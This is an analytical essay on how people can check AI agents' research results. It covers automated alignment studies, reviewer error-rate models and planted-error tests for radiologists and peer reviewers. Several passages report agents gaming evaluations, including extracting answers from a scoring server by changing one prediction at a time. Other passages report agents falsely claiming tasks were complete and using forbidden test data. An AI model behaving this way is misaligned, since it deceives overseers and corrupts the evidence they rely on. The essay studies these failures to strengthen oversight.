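Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of judging which of two chat responses people would prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents did not have the correct answers to the test questions. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score.

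Anthropic then tried two of the agents' methods on tasks not used to develop them. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, one of the agents' ideas improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance.

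Anthropic's summary calls that idea the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore not have had this test at all. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they adapted the idea was to blame. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who approved the original score would have been right about the score but could still have been wrong to expect the method to work elsewhere.

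The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. In coding, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, agents simply ran the programs. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up.

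Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on questions from a different source did not always help either, because the new questions could contain the same giveaway patterns. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, but a reviewer who looked only at the scores would have passed them.

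Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner made cheating harder in their August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents submitted the trained model itself and never saw the test questions.

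For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The evaluator then combined the fractions from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

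Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden for each kind of behaviour. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that the improvements extended beyond the questions the agents had optimised for, though beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test.

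The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. But the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the highest score favours attempts that did well by luck.

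A monitoring model flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had only rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor detected.

The check for side effects was much weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model did significantly worse on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The instruction test had 200 questions, so the check would usually miss a drop smaller than 11 to 13 percentage points. Every model passed the check, although scores on the instruction test fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

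Any one of those falls could have been chance. But if rises and falls were equally likely and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. The results were not fully independent, because some methods started from the same model, but the pattern suggests a real loss of ability. A reviewer who saw only that all ten had passed would have missed it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but cannot show that ability is unchanged.

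An agent's account of its work can be wrong even when a computer could have measured the outcome correctly. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 benchmark in which the best systems finished 20 of 97 scientific workflows. In one popular agent program, three-quarters of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A reviewer can catch a false claim of completion by reading the evaluator's output instead of the agent's summary. Chen and colleagues also had each agent describe its method in writing before it saw any result, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different.

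Checking automated results at once depends on having a suitable score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that tests scored this way cover only narrow, verifiable tasks, and for more open-ended work researchers have had to ask experts to grade the agents' papers.

### When the checker is wrong

Even a precise answer from a computer can be wrong if the program that checks it is faulty. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of agents a broad topic and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. One topic was optimization, which includes problems such as finding the cheapest way to run a factory. The cheapest solution may be too hard to find, but it is sometimes possible to prove a lower bound, for example that no solution can cost less than $900. The agents wrote software that calculated such bounds and saved the evidence for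 them in a file, called a certificate, for a separate program to check.

The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. In a later audit, an agent found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The program had not enforced conditions on the ranges of variables and the curvature of functions, and some supposedly exact calculations were off by up to about 0.0000000002.

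That rounding error is tiny, but a missing curvature condition can make a bound false. A common way to find a lower bound for a curve is to draw a tangent. This works if the curve bends upwards like a bowl, because the tangent never rises above it. If the curve bends downwards like a hill, the tangent lies above it and the bound is false. A checker that does not test which way the curve bends will accept the bound in either case.

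The agents repaired the software, withdrew their claim and rechecked every certificate.

| Stage | Problems with an accepted bound, of 289 |
|---|---|
| First report | 269 |
| Original certificates, after the repair | 188 |
| New run with the repaired software | 203 |

The recheck eliminated 81 of the 269 bounds, or 30%. The agents no longer had a valid proof of these bounds, but nobody showed that any of them was false, and a faulty argument can still lead to a true conclusion.

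Running the original checker again would have given 269 every time. Examining the checker itself exposed the problem. Lean has an advantage here because many projects rely on the same small kernel, which people can audit once for all of them, whereas the agents had built this checker for their own work.

Gusev and Bernal Neira say that agents found every known error in the project before any person had looked at the work. They did not have people independently review the same material, so their account does not show how many errors the agents missed. The figure of 203 depends on the repaired checker having no further faults.

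### Safety claims that no quick test settles

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. The company cannot safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so its researchers measure substitutes, such as whether the model is honest in tests, and judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere. A computer can check the test scores quickly, but not that judgment.

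Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is disastrously wrong, even without trying to deceive anyone. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment is systematically flawed, because agents trained on that judgment will make mistakes that reviewers with the same flaws are unlikely to notice.

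Bowkis and colleagues expect these mistakes to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because of how developers train the agents. Training that rewards work people approve of will remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they don't. A reviewer's sensitivity could then fall while the work appears to improve. Agents may also make mistakes people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

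A safety assessment can be wrong even if each study behind it is sound within its limits. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and nobody may know which ones.

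Other sciences have survived long-lasting errors because later work corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they could keep experimenting until they discovered they were wrong. But an overoptimistic safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to make these judgments well the first time.

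Their evidence that agents make serious errors comes from errors that somebody caught. In 29% of samples in one set of tests, for example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task. The claim that agents' undetected errors will be worse than people's is a prediction based on how agents learn, and it is difficult to test because reviewers miss those errors.

Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, was more hopeful. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they interpret experiments, make predictions and test them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. He thinks much safety research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

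On this account, agents could first do much of the experimental work, including experiments on how to evaluate research that has no direct test. For example, researchers might test whether physicists from other fields can use an AI system to reproduce recent string theory results that the system has never seen. Methods that worked there could then help people judge conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that agents could reach the level of top human safety researchers without major theoretical advances that nobody can test.

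He accepts many of Bowkis and colleagues' concerns. A safety assessment is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence, and a mistake in the assessment may leave no chance to try again. But he thinks people may be able to do most of the conceptual work needed at first. Bowkis and colleagues find that even work that looks crisp involves fuzzy judgments, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results.

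Carlsmith also disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how far success on checkable tasks can justify trusting a model on uncheckable ones. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still mark, and using the results to predict its performance on problems too hard to mark. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure whether the final step works, and that confirming that it works would take either a much better theory of how models generalise or a better way to evaluate the hardest tasks.

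Anthropic's April results give some support to both. A method that did well on chat and mathematics made a model worse at coding, so success on one task did not reliably predict success even on a related one. But the researchers found this by running another test, and many such tests could teach them when to expect a method to transfer. Those lessons would apply to tasks they cannot score only if the tasks are similar to the ones they tested.

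Chen and colleagues have already tried a version of what Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which one model helps to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. A reviewer could confirm the 65% by repeating the audit. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, and repeating the audit would not show how well the score predicts the model's behaviour in real use.

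## What delay and sparse checking do to a reviewer's record

Reviewers can count only those of their mistakes that have come to light. The count depends on how well they judge, but also on how many results other people retest and how long that takes. A simple model multiplies four quantities:

known errors = results accepted × share faulty × share ever retested × share already exposed

A retest here means a check thorough enough to reveal the fault, so rerunning buggy code doesn't count. The last term is the share of eventual discoveries made so far.

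### A reviewer's first year

Every input in this example is assumed. A reviewer accepts 200 results, evenly spaced over a year, and 10% of them are faulty. Somebody will eventually retest 15% of the faulty results, and the median delay from acceptance to detection is 12 months. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so a fault that will eventually be detected has the same chance of coming to light in each month that it remains hidden. Three-quarters of these faults come to light within 24 months.

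At the end of December, a fault accepted in early January has had almost a year to surface, so if anyone is ever going to find it, the chance that they already have is nearly 50%. For a fault accepted in late December, the chance is close to zero. The average over the whole year is:

share already exposed = 1 − 0.5 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.28

The expected number of known errors is therefore 200 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.28, or about 0.84. The reviewer has accepted 20 faulty results and will probably know of one or none. Each has a 4.18% chance of having come to light, so the chance that none has is 0.9582²⁰, or 43%.

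Waiting longer raises the expected number of known errors from that first year's work to 1.9 after two years and 2.5 after three, but never above three. On average, the other 17 faulty results stay on the record as successes.

### Correcting the error rate

With 0.84 known errors in 200 results, the reviewer's apparent error rate is 0.4%. The true rate is 10%, about 24 times higher. A reviewer who began the year nervous about signing off agents' work could easily relax on this evidence, and so could their manager.

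The model can also be used in reverse to estimate the true fault rate. Dividing 0.4% by the share already exposed (0.28) corrects for delay and gives 1.5%, the share of results that people will eventually know to be faulty. Dividing that by the share ever retested (0.15) gives the true rate of 10%. The second step resembles the Begg–Greenes correction for unverified scans, and likewise assumes that the faults people retest are typical of the rest.

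The correction is right on average, but no reviewer has 0.84 known errors. Each has a whole number of them:

| Known errors at year's end | Chance | Apparent error rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 2 | 15% | 1% | 24% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 1.5% or more | 36% or more |

Discovering a single error can move a reviewer from an apparently perfect record to a worse-than-average one. At 95% confidence, a record with no known errors is consistent with a true error rate as high as 36%, and a record with one known error is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.3% to 66%.

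The record is also a poor way to rank reviewers. Suppose a second reviewer accepts ten faulty results among 200, half as many as the first. If a laboratory promoted whoever had fewer known errors at the end of the year, it would choose the better reviewer 44% of the time and the worse one 17% of the time. The other 39% of the time, the two would be tied.

More data would narrow the range. After five years at the same pace, a typical reviewer would have 11 known errors, which would put the true rate between about 5% and 18%. Fifty reviewers with the same error rate would together have about 42 known errors after one year, which would narrow the range to 7–14%. The pooled record could help a large laboratory decide whether its reviewing as a whole needs attention, but it would not show which reviewers were responsible.

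These calculations assume that the laboratory knows the true median delay. If it estimates the delay from the errors found so far, the estimate will be too short, because slow discoveries haven't happened yet. In the example, the errors known at the end of the first year would have a median delay of about three months, when the true median is 12. Using three months in the correction would give an average error rate of 4.2% instead of 10%.

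Misjudging the delay can also slow learning. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated four ways for a decision-maker to learn how to allocate resources. All four reliably found the best allocation when the decision-maker judged the delay correctly. When they misjudged it, learning was much slower, and many runs settled on a poor allocation or kept shifting among several. A reviewer who expects bad results to fail within three months could make a similar mistake by treating every result that hasn't failed by then as confirmed.

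### A mammography reader's year

A busy screening radiologist has a much better record to learn from. Suppose one reads 5,000 mammograms in a year, the number England's screening programme requires, and catches 25 of the 28 cancers that the radiologist and the second reader find between them.

Both assumptions are reasonable. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports 5.9 cancers found per 1,000 examinations in Norway's programme, or about 30 in 5,000. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) reports that first readers in England who see 2,000 cases a year detect 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women and miss 0.97 that the second reader catches. They therefore find 89% of the cancers that either reader finds, or about 25 out of 28.

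Even so, the radiologist's sensitivity remains uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of 73% to 96%. Over 28 cancers, that is the difference between missing seven or eight and missing one.

The 89% also leaves out cancers that both readers missed. England's database does not link interval cancers to individual readers, so a reader's figures exclude them. Studies that include them find much lower sensitivity. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, individual radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. *Screening mammography*, which used data from the Copenhagen region, put the sensitivity of first readers at 65.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 69.4%. That precision required 578 cancers, and a radiologist who sees 28 a year would need more than 20 years to see that many.

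Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many mammograms a US radiologist must read before an auditor can be confident that their cancer detection rate is adequate. They set the minimum rate at 2.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, which the lowest tenth of radiologists fall below. A radiologist with the median rate of 4.4 must read 2,770 mammograms to show that they exceed the minimum, but US radiologists read an average of 1,777 a year. A radiologist with the median recall rate needs to read only 120 to show that their recall rate is acceptable.

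Burnside and colleagues then examined three years of data on four radiologists at their own institution. Seven of the 12 yearly detection rates were too imprecise to classify. Two of the four radiologists had a year below the minimum, although all four were clearly adequate over the three years combined. Those two might have had to retrain, despite being competent, if they had been judged on that year alone. Combining years avoids this, but Burnside and colleagues point out that older data may no longer reflect a radiologist's current skill.

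At the assumed rates, a reviewer of AI experiments would wait nearly 11 years for 28 of their errors to come to light. The radiologist's sensitivity can be estimated because their 28 cases include both successes and failures, but the reviewer's known errors are all failures. Nobody can tell how many faults the reviewer caught without also investigating the results the reviewer rejected.

### Which assumption matters most

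Each row below changes one assumed figure and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Expected known errors | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 43% |
| Median delay of 3 months | 2.0 | 12% |
| Median delay of 24 months | 0.46 | 62% |
| 5% of faults ever retested | 0.28 | 76% |
| 50% of faults ever retested | 2.8 | 5% |
| 5% of accepted results faulty | 0.42 | 65% |
| 20% of accepted results faulty | 1.7 | 18% |
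| 1,000 results accepted | 4.2 | 1% |

Because the model multiplies its terms, doubling any one of them doubles the number of known errors, but some terms can increase more than others. If every discovery came immediately, the share already exposed would rise from 28% to 100%, and the expected number of known errors from 0.84 to three. If somebody eventually retested every faulty result but the delay stayed the same, the number would rise to 5.6. Sparse checking is therefore the bigger problem in this example, and waiting longer doesn't fix it. Delay would matter more only if people eventually retested over 28% of the faulty results.

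The distribution of delays matters as well as the median. If every error took exactly 12 months to discover, for instance because other groups always waited for publication before trying a result, the median would be the same but no errors would be known at the end of the year.

The table also shows why a falling error count is ambiguous. Halving either the share of results that are faulty or the share of faults that are retested halves the expected count. A laboratory whose known errors fall from eight to four might have better reviewers, or it might have reassigned the staff who used to repeat experiments.

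### Replaced agents, shared faults and prominent claims

In the example, the same agents produce all of the year's results, but laboratories change models often. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran some of their earliest agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026. They used its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, for most of the later work.

Assume that a laboratory replaces its agents every two months. The reviewer accepts about 33 results from each model, of which three or four are faulty. On average, 0.5 errors per model will ever be discovered, and only 0.03 while the model is still in use. At that rate, the reviewer would learn of an error in time to change how they review the model that made it about once every 36 models, or once every six years.

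A reviewer can still learn from an error that surfaces late. The DeepSpeed fault depended on a software library, not on who or what wrote the experiment, so a reviewer who learned from it to compare baselines with published scores could do the same with any model. But the reviewer's sense of how often a particular model makes a certain kind of mistake, such as reporting a test it didn't run, goes out of date.

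Shared faults make the record even less informative. The example assumes 20 separate faults, each with its own chance of discovery. Suppose instead that a single bug spoiled all 20 results and was as likely to be discovered as any one of those faults. The expected number of known errors would still be 0.84, but the reviewer would have a 96% chance of knowing of none and a 4% chance of learning of all 20 together. With four bugs that each spoil five results, the chance of knowing of none is 84%. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, a faulty checking program invalidated the evidence for 81 results at once.

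A shared bug can also be easier to find, because each affected result is another chance to notice it. If each of the 20 results has an independent 4.18% chance of a revealing retest in the first year, the chance that at least one exposes the bug is 57%. A laboratory that traced the bug to its other results would then learn about all 20, but its reviewer would still have only one lesson, because the 20 errors came from a single oversight.

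The 15% chance of a retest is an average too, and people are more likely to retest prominent claims. Suppose that 20 of the 200 results are prominent, and that others eventually retest 60% of those but only 10% of the remaining 180, which still makes 15% overall. If the reviewer took special care over the prominent results and let through one faulty result among them and 19 among the rest, others will eventually find 2.5 errors on average. Dividing by 15% gives an estimate of about 17 errors, or 8.3% of the 200 results, when the true rate is 10%.

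The bias can also go the other way. Bugs can produce surprising results, which are more likely to attract attention. If six of the 20 faults were among the prominent results, others would eventually find five errors and the estimate would be 16.7%. To correct for this, the laboratory would need separate retesting rates for prominent and obscure work, but these are hard to estimate because few errors in obscure work ever surface.

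### How people learn from late answers

Even reviewers who eventually receive an answer may not give it enough weight. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) asked people to choose repeatedly between colours or patterns worth different numbers of points. Participants saw some of the points straight after each choice and the rest after the next one. Both parts counted equally towards their pay, which they received at the end.

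In one experiment, the points participants saw first had 2.4 times as much influence on their later choices as the points that came afterward. In another, they had 1.4 times as much. In the first experiment, participants picked the better option 88% of the time when it showed more of its points immediately than the worse option did, but 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when the worse option showed more. The bias toward points seen first grew with practice.

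A reviewer also gets some evidence on the day of the sign-off, when the code runs, the charts look sensible and the score goes up, and some later, such as a failed replication that may arrive after a year. If delaying information by one choice can halve its influence, a year's delay might reduce it further, though this is an extrapolation from a simple game. A reviewer may also remember a failed replication better than a few missing points, because it is more striking.

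Late feedback does more harm when the judgment is hard to put into words. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, had students sort rectangles of dots into two categories. Some were told whether they were right after each answer, others only after every sixth answer. When the category depended on the rectangle's size alone, final accuracy was almost the same with immediate feedback (85%) and delayed feedback (84%). When students had to combine size with the density of the dots, accuracy was 82% with immediate feedback and 71% with delayed feedback.

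Those averages leave out students who never learned the task. In the harder version, Edmunds and colleagues excluded eight of the 24 students with late feedback and two of the 20 with immediate feedback, so late feedback probably did more harm than the averages show. The late feedback was also less specific. Students heard a tone for each correct answer in the group of six and then one for each wrong answer, which told them how many they had got wrong but not which ones. A reviewer who receives only an annual error count likewise doesn't learn which judgments were wrong.

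The experiment suggests that reviewers could still learn simple rules from late feedback, such as always checking the learning rate of the baseline. They would find it harder to develop an overall sense that a result looks wrong, which draws on many small cues. But the effect of delay on more complicated rules varied with the images Edmunds and colleagues used, and they concluded that neither main theory of category learning easily explained their findings.

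Delay can also change what people try to achieve. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020), experienced managers and members of the general public ran a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies that produced quick results, even when slower ones were better. Delay and uncertainty also led people to keep their initial strategy. The managers were more confident in their initial ideas, so they did worse than the general participants when the simulation did not work as they expected.

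A senior scientist who reviews agents' work could have the same disadvantage. Years of checking people's experiments teach a reviewer where to expect mistakes, which helps if agents make similar ones. If agents make different mistakes, the scientist may be slower than a newcomer to notice them, and a record with no known errors gives the scientist no reason to reconsider those expectations.

Simulations in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* suggest that the complexity of the learning problem grows exponentially with the delay. If an organisation makes ten yes-or-no decisions before it sees an outcome, 1,024 different sequences of decisions could have preceded it. Sign-off avoids some of this confusion, because a failed replication can usually be traced to one accepted result and one named reviewer. It helps less when a product fails after drawing on dozens of accepted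 results, because that failure can't be traced to a single result or reviewer in the same way.

### Results that arrive faster than reviews

Reviewers who are short of time have less chance to learn from past decisions. Gusev and Bernal Neira grouped their agents' output into 45 potential papers and eight proposals for laboratory experiments. They assumed a pace of three working days per item, so one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review all 53 fully. The agents had produced the material in a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month.

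This is an estimate of the work remaining, not a measurement of how long the reviews took. Other projects have the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the system ScientistTwo, which generated 86 papers, 33 of which human reviewers read. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

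A backlog adds to the delay. If one person reviewed the 53 items in order, the last would wait seven months for a decision. With a median of 12 more months between acceptance and the discovery of a fault, half of the discoverable faults in that item would still be hidden 19 months after the agents did the work. If the laboratory changed models every two months, it would have replaced those agents nine times by then.

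The assumed reviewer, who accepts 200 results a year, could not spend three days on each, because that would take 600 working days and a year has about 220. Even with no other duties and no rejected results to read, the reviewer would have about one day per result. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that if careers depend on how much people review, reviewers will be tempted to approve more than they can read, since outsiders can't tell from a signature whether a review took place.

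Retesting 15% of the year's accepted results, at three days each, would take 90 working days. A reviewer who did this personally would have to accept far fewer new results or spend even less time on each, and spending less time would probably let more faults through.

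## Testing reviewers on cases with known answers

A laboratory can test a reviewer on results it already knows to be sound or faulty and reveal the answers as soon as the reviewer finishes, rather than waiting for mistakes to come to light. Such a test often uses planted errors, which are faults that somebody puts into a case on purpose. A test can include 12 planted errors, whereas the reviewer in the earlier example would need more than five years of ordinary work to hear of 12 real ones.

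### Mammograms with known diagnoses

British radiologists have been able to test themselves on cases with known answers since 1991, when the PERFORMS scheme introduced such tests for breast screening. Australia's version, BREAST, began in 2011. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that these tests exist because audits mainly inform the screening service, so individual radiologists find it hard to identify their own errors.

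*Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) describes the BREAST tests, each of which contains 60 real cases in random order, 20 with cancer and 40 without. A biopsy confirmed each cancer, and each normal case comes from a woman whose next screen, two years later, was also negative. The organisers deliberately include cancers that are hard to see.

Readers view the images on high-resolution screens like those in their clinics. They rate each case from 1 (normal) to 5, where 3 or more means they suspect cancer, and mark where they think the cancer is. When they finish, the software compares their scores with other readers' and lets them review every case and see the true location of any cancer. The test takes just under an hour and a half on average. The busy radiologist in the earlier example would need more than eight months of screening to encounter 20 cancers, and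 much longer to learn about the missed ones.

Requiring readers to mark the location of a suspected cancer prevents them from getting full credit for a lucky guess. When BreastScreen Australia's readers took the test at their own clinics, they called 78% of the cancer cases suspicious but marked only 69% of the cancers in the right place. Likewise, in a test for reviewers of experiments, a reviewer who rejects a faulty result for an irrelevant reason should not get credit for finding the fault.

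### Whether the scores predict anything, and whether practice helps

Qenam and colleagues compared the test results of 41 readers in New South Wales with the change in their average cancer detection rates in real screening, from the two years before the year of their first test to the two years after it. Readers with higher sensitivity on the test tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. But readers with higher specificity tended to improve less (−0.53), and two measures of overall accuracy had almost no relationship with improvement (0.07 and 0.09).

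The readers whose detection rates rose had correctly identified a median of 66.5% of the normal test cases as normal, compared with 83% for those whose rates fell. The test may therefore have picked out readers who were quick to suspect cancer rather than those who were best at telling it from normal tissue. A radiologist can find more cancers by recalling more women, and the analysis did not include recall rates.

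Across all 41 readers, the median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 per 10,000 screens, a difference that could have been due to chance. The 28 who improved had started with lower rates than the 13 who got worse, so some of the change was probably regression to the mean. In earlier studies, the same team reported that test-takers improved more than colleagues who had never taken the test, but keener radiologists may be more likely to take it. This study measured how readers changed, so it doesn't show whether high scorers miss fewer cancers than low scorers in the same year.

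A small experiment in Vietnam looked more directly at practice with feedback. Earlier work had shown that radiologists there often missed spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from the centre. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 radiologists a training set in which 19 of the 22 cancers were spiculated masses, showed them the answers, and then gave them an ordinary BREAST test with different cases.

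The radiologists found about 60% of the spiculated masses in the second set, up from about 50% in the first. They also raised far more false alarms, and specificity fell by 18.5%. A measure of how well they separated cancer cases from normal ones fell by 5.4%. The second set was harder and there was no comparison group, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the feedback. But after a training set full of one kind of cancer, the radiologists may just have become more likely to report cancer, whether or not it was there.

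### Planted errors in journal peer review

Reviewing scientific papers is closer to reviewing agent-run experiments, and the *BMJ*, a medical journal, has tested its reviewers on a large scale. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and changed the titles. They then added 14 errors to each, nine of them major, and sent the papers to the journal's reviewers over about a year.

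*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the 607 participants, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They did about as well on the second and third papers, finding 2.71 and 3.0. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

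After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some received a package to study at home, and the rest had no training. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the home-study group 3.14, and the untrained group 2.13. About six months later, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues had adjusted for the reviewers' original scores. About four in five of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

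The result is discouraging for short courses but weaker evidence against feedback, because the training covered what editors want and how to appraise a trial. Schroter and colleagues do not describe showing each reviewer the errors they had missed, whereas a BREAST test ends by showing radiologists theirs.

Most reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper even though they had missed most of its errors. They were right to reject it, but the number of errors made that decision easy. If a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of noticing each major error (2.58 out of 9), the reviewer will notice at least one of nine errors 95% of the time. In a paper with a single major error, the same reviewer will miss it 71% of the time. A laboratory that wants to know whether its reviewers would stop a result with one serious fault should therefore test them on such results.

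Trials like this are unusual. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, covered 22 randomised trials, and only two used papers with added errors. The others used ordinary submissions, for which nobody has a complete list of errors to check the reviews against. Some evidence suggests that structure helps more than a general lesson. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online tool were better than journals' usual process at noticing inadequate reporting of trials. However, it is easier to write a checklist for finding missing information than for finding a false conclusion.

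### An agent-written paper with 36 planted errors

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on work by AI agents. In the DiscoveryAgent system, agents carry out a long research project, and a scientist can choose the hypothesis for each round. The system records every step, including the agents' reasoning, code and intermediate results. A separate "audit agent" can search this record and answer a scientist's questions about it, but in the test it could not change anything or run new experiments.

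The test paper came from a project to predict how mutations affect proteins. AI wrote up the project in the style of an academic paper, and language models then proposed 75 ways to make the paper misrepresent what the agents had done. Queen and colleagues discarded duplicates and changes that would be either easy or almost impossible to find in the time available. A language model put the remaining 36 into the paper.

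The team randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to two groups of four. One group had the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but could not use AI. The other group also had the saved records and the audit agent. Each researcher had one self-timed hour to report errors as they would in a conference review, giving the location and an explanation for each. A finding counted as a match only if it identified the specific claim that was wrong.

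| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Share of the 36 errors found | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues emphasise that the group with the audit agent found 14 times as many errors as the group without it. That ratio depends on a single finding, because the four reviewers without the agent found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. With so few people, one very able reviewer can also make a large difference. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so chance would put the four best reviewers in the audit group once in 70 times.

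The sample is too small to measure the size of the benefit. Even a larger sample would not show whether the benefit came from the AI assistant, the detailed record of the research or the combination, because one group had both and the other had neither. Most researchers who review code can already ask an AI tool about it, so a more useful comparison would give both groups an ordinary coding assistant and only one group the records.

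Even with help, the average reviewer missed 32 or 33 of the 36 errors. The one-hour limit was part of the reason, since someone who reports eight findings in an hour could not have reported 36. But a reviewer who signs off 200 results a year has only about a day for each, and a real research project can produce tens of thousands of lines of code. The low score of the group without help suggests that giving reviewers the code is a weak safeguard if they have no practical way to search it.

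### Findings that matched no planted error

In the audit group, 19 of the 33 findings did not match any planted error, and in the other group 20 of 21 did not. These should not all be counted as false alarms, because the agents may have made mistakes of their own, and a reviewer who noticed one would have got no credit for it. In a later part of the same project, an audit agent discovered that the research agents had downloaded test data they were not supposed to use, a fault nobody had planted.

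Some of the findings were probably mistaken, though, and an audit agent can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. In one session, an agent reported a numerical error that did not exist and withdrew the claim only after the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. A reviewer who trusted the agent more might have submitted the finding.

Someone independent would have to investigate every unmatched finding to tell real faults from false alarms. Until then, the results measure only how much checking the reports would require. A laboratory that followed up every finding would check about 2.4 findings for each planted error it confirmed using the audit group's reports, and 21 using the other group's.

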